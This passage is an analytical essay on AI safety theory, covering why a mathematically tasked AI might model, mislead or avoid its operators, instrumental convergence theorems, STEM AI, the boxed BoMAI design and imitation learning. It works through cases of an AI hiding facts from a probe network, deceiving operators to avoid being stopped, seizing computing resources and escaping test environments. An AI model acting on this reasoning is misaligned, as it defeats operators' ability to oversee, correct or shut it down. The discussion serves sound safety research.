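Developers could instead train a second network to extract facts about people from inside the system, and penalise the system during training whenever the second network succeeded. The second network has to learn from somewhere which answers are right, but if it already contains the facts, its success doesn't show that the system contains them too. If developers limit the second network's training or computing power to stop it from learning the facts independently, the system may be able to encode them in a form the second network can't detect.

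Cryptographers deal with a similar problem by assuming that an attacker knows their method and keeping only a key secret. A randomly chosen key is easier to protect than facts about people because it leaves no trace in anything else. Hiding the altered tests worked in ImpossibleBench for much the same reason. Christiano sometimes hopes to make the training process too complicated for a system to predict by including other AI systems in it, and he compares this to hiding a key. Rather than hide information about humans, he strongly prefers to use methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He would reconsider hiding that information only if the other approaches failed.

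## A machine with a purely mathematical goal in a physical world

Hiding information about people from a system does little good if the system has a reason to look for it. An old thought experiment suggests that a machine could have such a reason even if its only goal were mathematical. A powerful AI is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis. More computers would help, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process. According to the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the idea possibly comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes to Minsky a version in which the machine uses up only the Earth.

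Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, but the thought experiment never depended on that particular problem being hard. Long before the machine could rearrange planets, it would need computers that belong to somebody. The owners can sell them, lend them, guard them or switch them off. A machine that plans to get more computers therefore seems to need information about people, even though its goal doesn't involve them.

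### Two goals that sound alike

"Prove the Riemann hypothesis" can describe two different goals. One is to choose the best next step inside a formal system. If s is the list of statements proved so far and a is a possible next step, the system looks for the step with the smallest

L(s, a) = length of the shortest proof that begins with s and continues with a

The system can only estimate L, but L is a mathematical fact, so it stays the same even if the computer loses power or its owner goes bankrupt.

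The other goal is to make it true that a physical computer outputs a proof. A machine with this goal looks for the action with the highest

P(some computer prints a valid proof | action)

This probability depends on the hardware, the electricity supply and anyone who can shut off either. People are relevant to the machine's plan only if it has the physical goal.

The goal of playing good chess has the same ambiguity. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine with this goal should try to stay switched on, since it can't play when it is off. That follows if the goal is for good chess to be played in the world, but not for AlphaZero, which searches for the best move in a given position. Its search covers the moves open to both players, which don't include unplugging the machine, and more computing power would improve its moves without changing that.

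AlphaProof is similar by design, because the moves it searches are commands in Lean. A general language model that works on a proof for hours with access to a computer is harder to classify. It can write programs, run them and look for more memory, so other people can affect whether its actions succeed. Nobody has written its goal as a formula, and its training determines whether it behaves as if it had the formal goal or the physical one.

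### A ten-day run

Suppose that a proof search takes ten days on a rented computer cluster, and that each day there is a 5% chance that the operators stop it. Perhaps another customer pays more, or somebody thinks the search is a waste of electricity. The search finishes with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The operators therefore prevent a machine with the physical goal from finishing about four proofs in ten. But if all it can do is run this one search, it gains nothing by predicting them, because information about the operators helps only if some available action changes the chance of finishing. Similarly, a robot whose repairs never fail gains nothing from knowing the engineer's timetable.

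The machine might be able to wait for the holidays. If the operators stop only 1% of runs per day during that period, a search started at the beginning of it finishes 90% of the time. This requires a statistical model of humans, which can be little more than a calendar. Or the machine might be able to send progress reports. If the operators mostly stop searches that seem to be getting nowhere, and a daily report cuts the risk to 2% per day, the search finishes 82% of the time. The machine then needs a behavioural model to predict how operators respond to reports. If it words each report to address a particular operator's doubts, it needs a psychological model as well.

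A third option is for the machine to save its work every night and resume after an interruption. If a stop loses only that day's work, the search takes an average of 10/0.95 days, or about ten and a half, and always finishes eventually. The machine no longer needs to predict what anyone will do, because knowing when the holidays fall would save it at most about half a day, even if it could start at once.

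Saved work doesn't help if the operators cancel the project permanently. The calculation here covers that case, unlike the theorem about general agents and world models, whose proof requires repeated attempts. The calculation requires only a chance of being stopped and an action that changes that chance. Its conclusion is weaker, though. It shows that a particular machine would benefit from predicting its operators, given the actions available to it, not that every capable planner must learn to do so.

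Even a machine that can only choose between proof methods may benefit from modeling its operators. Suppose that, if allowed to finish, a ten-day search always finds a proof and a three-day search finds one 65% of the time. If there is a 5% risk each day that the operators stop the search, the long search succeeds 60% of the time and the short one 56%. At a 10% daily risk, the figures are 35% and 47%, so the machine should choose the short search. Its choice of proof method therefore depends on how patient the operators are. A system with the formal goal would make the same choice in both cases, because the length of a proof doesn't depend on anyone's patience.

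### From useful means to useful knowledge of people

A single example can't show that the pressure is general. The argument that it might be starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. These tendencies are to model their own operation and improve themselves, make their goals precise and protect them from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom's later list contains self-preservation, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

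Neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's includes modelling people. The closest items are self-modelling on Omohundro's and better thinking on Bostrom's, but a machine could improve at both without learning anything about its operators. Any reason to model people has to come from its usefulness for other goals on the lists. If almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and get more computers, and people control the switches and the computers, then information about people is useful for almost any goal.

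This inference is reasonable, but it can fail at more points than the original thesis can. More computers may not help with the task, people may not control what the machine needs next, or the machine may be able to work around people, as it does when it saves its progress overnight.

### A universe of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the older argument about resources into theorems. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the actions open to it there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent adds up the value of the final state of every region,

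U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and follows a plan that makes the total as large as possible. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same in every state.

The theorems concern what the agent does in a region it is indifferent to. Suppose gathering resources there eventually yields at least as much as it uses, the way solar panels return the energy that went into making them. If gathering them is compatible with some optimal plan for the other regions, then at least one optimal plan includes it. This result is weak because leaving the region alone might be just as good. Under the second, stronger theorem, if the gathered resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

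A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's total. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if

value elsewhere with the region's resources − best value elsewhere without them > Δ

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently becomes an X, and it spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It tries to get as many 1s as possible, and counts those in some regions more than others. If one region counts for nothing and the rest start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the region counts for something, the agent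 leaves at most one 0 in it and burns the other bits or sets them to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of this region as the one where people live, in which case those people are unlikely to get what they wanted.

The model supports the claim that resources are useful for many goals, but it offers much less evidence about human modelling because it contains no people. The region that stands for the humans' home is a row of bits that doesn't resist the agent or bargain with it. The agent also knows in advance what each of its actions will do, so it can't gain by learning anything. If a region contains other agents, Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to assume that the agent has some general method for predicting the results of its actions there. The theorems therefore presuppose that the agent can predict people where necessary, and don't show why it would learn to.

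Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and suggest that a model of more limited agents might reveal further convergent means. Their examples are computing power, mathematical facts that take a lot of computation to establish, and greater rationality. They don't list information about people, though a limited agent in a populated region would presumably have a use for it.

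Their discussion of trade comes closer to the subject. Earlier critics had argued that a powerful AI would treat people well because cooperation pays. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that such an agent will trade only for as long as trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. Suppose that the owner of a data centre would accept one of two offers, and that the machine can make only one and doesn't know which to choose. It could instead seize the computers, with a probability f of success. Without information about the owner, its best chance is whichever is larger, f or one half. With the information, it always succeeds. The information is worth

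1 − max(f, ½)

which is 0.5 for a weak machine, 0.1 for one that can seize the computers nine times in ten, and nothing for one that never fails. The pressure to understand the owner falls as the machine becomes able to do without the owner's consent, much as it did for the repair robot and its engineer. Human modelling is therefore most valuable to machines that still depend on people.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

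Other philosophers doubt that the convergence is strong enough to predict much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims about power: that it would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading theorems establish the third claim.

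Human modelling requires much less than the third claim, because a machine can benefit from knowing when its operators go on holiday without seeking control over humanity. The second claim still has to hold, since information about people could be useful to a machine that never looks for it. But looking up a holiday calendar takes little effort and hurts nobody, so a machine's other values would rarely rule it out. Usefulness is therefore probably more likely to lead a machine to seek simple facts about people than to seek power.

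Thorstad also gives a reason for optimism, but it depends on the system having a model of humans. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. An answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a system would do in a real one. Still, the model could give that answer only because it had learned from human writing what people mean when they ask for a cure. A prover trained from axioms alone would have no such knowledge to limit how it interprets "settle the Riemann hypothesis".

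### Random desires and later choices

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asking whether rationality alone makes some of its choices more likely than others. Gallow finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

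To see the last of the three biases, suppose Sia can settle for one outcome now or keep three others open and choose between them later. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best, keeping the three open is better three times in four. But Gallow points out that having more choices isn't the same as having more power in the ordinary sense. If Sia's only aim is to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Whether an advantage is worth pursuing depends on what the agent has to give up to get it, and how much that matters depends on what the agent wants.

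The bias against leaving things to chance is probably the most relevant to human modelling. People are hard to predict, so learning about them leaves less to chance. But the bias favours predictable surroundings at most, and a machine can also get those by avoiding people, for example by moving its work to a computer that nobody else uses.

Gallow's results count against a general thesis about unknown desires. They have little bearing on the ten-day run, where the goal and the available actions are known, so one can directly calculate the value of information about the operators. The Riemann machine example neither relies on nor proves a theorem about most possible goals.

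In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a view between these positions, finding at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney notes that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such an agent may gain much from predicting the people who stand in its way, but little once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

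### How the machine selects its plans

Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking are among those Thorstad examines, objects to a different part of the argument. Some writers claim that the danger lies in the set of possible plans, not in how any AI thinks, because most plans that achieve something very difficult are harmful. Turner replies that the world determines which plans would work and how well, but not which plan a system chooses. Predicting that choice requires assumptions about how the system generates and selects plans.

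Suppose that in the ten-day run, the best plan that leaves the operators alone succeeds 60% of the time, and a plan to mislead them succeeds 90% of the time. The gap of 30 percentage points depends on the cluster and the people who run it. A system that ranks plans only by their chance of success will choose to mislead the operators. One that discards any plan involving deception will choose the 60% plan, and one that never generates plans about operators won't detect the gap.

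Turner's objection doesn't change how valuable the information is, but it limits what one can infer from that value. It also distinguishes two ways a system can lack a human model. The system may have no information about its operators, or it may have the information but choose in a way that never uses it to influence them. Turner accepts that training a system hard for success may, by default, produce one that selects harmful plans. This weaker claim is about training methods, so evidence about training would have to settle it.

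### STEM AI

If pursuing a physical goal leads a system to include people in its plans, developers could try to keep it focused on the formal problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, by Evan Hubinger, describes one such approach, STEM AI, which would train a system only on abstract technical problems and inspect it to check that it is reasoning only about those problems.

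Hubinger has two doubts about whether this would be enough. The first is that the best systems of this kind would probably still have instrumental goals that put them in conflict with people. The Riemann machine shows how this could happen. If the goal is to solve more problems, and more computers would let a system do that, then the best problem-solver will get more computers. Training on abstract problems doesn't prevent this by itself, because "solve the problem" can still mean the physical goal. Hubinger hopes the inspections could stop such a system from arising in practice, even if it would score best in theory.

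The other doubt is that a system that thinks only about mathematics could build one that also thinks about other things. Suppose a STEM AI writes a program to search for proofs, and the program learns to plan. The program may then work out who owns the neighbouring computing cluster, even though the developers find nothing about people when they look inside the original system.

Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent any search for ways to achieve goals from arising inside the system, or they could allow such searches but make sure that all of them are myopic, meaning they ignore later consequences. A myopic prover would have no reason to secure computers for next week, but information about people could still be useful to it, as it was to the robot with one-step goals. Hubinger suggests that leaving out human models may make these remedies easier, because a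 system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent.

A STEM AI would have a narrower range of uses, though its work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could still bring enormous benefits. Hubinger notes that it could not help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, since its safety would come from not thinking about people. He thinks it could even leave the world worse off, because its technology could make powerful AI easier to build while researchers knew no more about how to make it safe.

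### A sealed room with an operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that can be as general as one likes but has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a room with a human operator, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

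BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. If it persuaded the operator to go out and buy it a thousand computers, every reward for that episode would be fixed by the time the operator was through the door, so the computers couldn't raise any of them. Changing the outside world is therefore no use to it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent. AIXI would eventually learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could find a way to take over the world and control that key, it would do so.

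BoMAI has to learn how its world works, which creates a difficulty. Its past rewards fit the theory that reward is whatever the operator gives. They fit equally well with the theory that reward is whatever number sits in a certain memory cell. An agent that held the second theory might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells gets a starting weight proportional to

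β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

If β is one half, ten extra cells divide a theory's weight by 1,024. A theory must track the outside world during the episode if, in that theory, BoMAI's actions affect its reward by changing that world. A theory that concerns only the room can hold the outside world fixed until the door opens.

The safety proof rests on three strong assumptions. First, the true theory of the world must be among those BoMAI considers, which in practice means BoMAI has to consider something like every computable theory. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody could run such an agent. Second, every sufficiently accurate harmful theory must need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence that programs playing in larger simulated environments use more memory, but call it only a proof of concept. Third, the computer must not have been tampered with. Under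 these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI will eventually stop using harmful theories for good approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof doesn't establish when this will happen.

The design still leaves pressure to model people, though it removes a reason to influence those outside the room. The operator decides the reward, so BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator. Cohen and colleagues point out that this selects for correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. If the operator walks out after six steps of a ten-step episode, BoMAI also loses the reward from the last four. This is much like the problem of operators who might stop the ten-day run. Predicting the operator's doubts and patience could therefore be very valuable, and the room concentrates all the planning pressure on that one person.

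BoMAI contains other human models by design. While it learns, it sometimes hands control to a human mentor, and it keeps a range of theories about how that mentor chooses actions. It must also predict how the operator will have changed after a night at home. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even without observing it directly.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis could proceed without an operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues allow an automatic program to give the rewards for simple tasks, and a proof checker such as Lean could do so here. The agent would then have no operator to convince or to keep from leaving and ending the episode, though it might look for errors in the checker. The remaining pressure to model people for planning would come mostly from the mentor and from anyone able to cut the power during an episode.

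### Knowing about people and modelling one's effects on them

A system can hold a lot of information about people without representing any way it could affect them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter develop this distinction for systems that learn to imitate humans. They reply to Yudkowsky, who worried that a very good predictor might contain a part that decides what to think about next. That part would aim at accurate predictions and might discover that the best way to get them is to take control of the world's resources.

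Cohen and Hutter compare two models such a part could have of its own actions. In Model N, its actions affect only the computation it belongs to. In Model M, they also affect the outside world, because the computer running that computation is on Earth. Both models contain plenty of information about people, since the system's job is to predict them.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a good model of the Earth does not automatically include Model M, even though the Earth includes the computer. To choose between actions, a system has to predict what would follow from each of them, including those it never takes. A description of the Earth as it is covers only the action that happens. Model M also has to link the other possible actions to events on the Earth, which makes it more complicated. If the system's computations have never had a visible effect outside before they finished, Model N explains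 its past equally well, and a learner that prefers simpler explanations will choose it.

For the ten-day run, the difference is between

P(operators stop the run) and P(operators stop the run | the machine does a)

Pressure to predict can give a system knowledge about people, as it does in a system that reads thousands of old maintenance logs. A planner choosing between sending a report and staying silent needs to know how people would respond to each choice. The robots that froze in pedestrian crowds predicted where people would walk, but had no model of how people would make way for them. A prover that started from human text could likewise know a lot about mathematicians and operators without any model of how its own outputs affect them.

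The argument is weaker for general models that work as agents. They write messages that people answer and run programs that change other computers, so their experience contains effects that Model N can't explain. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and got into other systems. A developer who wanted a prover to stick with Model N would have to avoid giving it such experience, perhaps by having a checker score each proof before anyone outside could see it.
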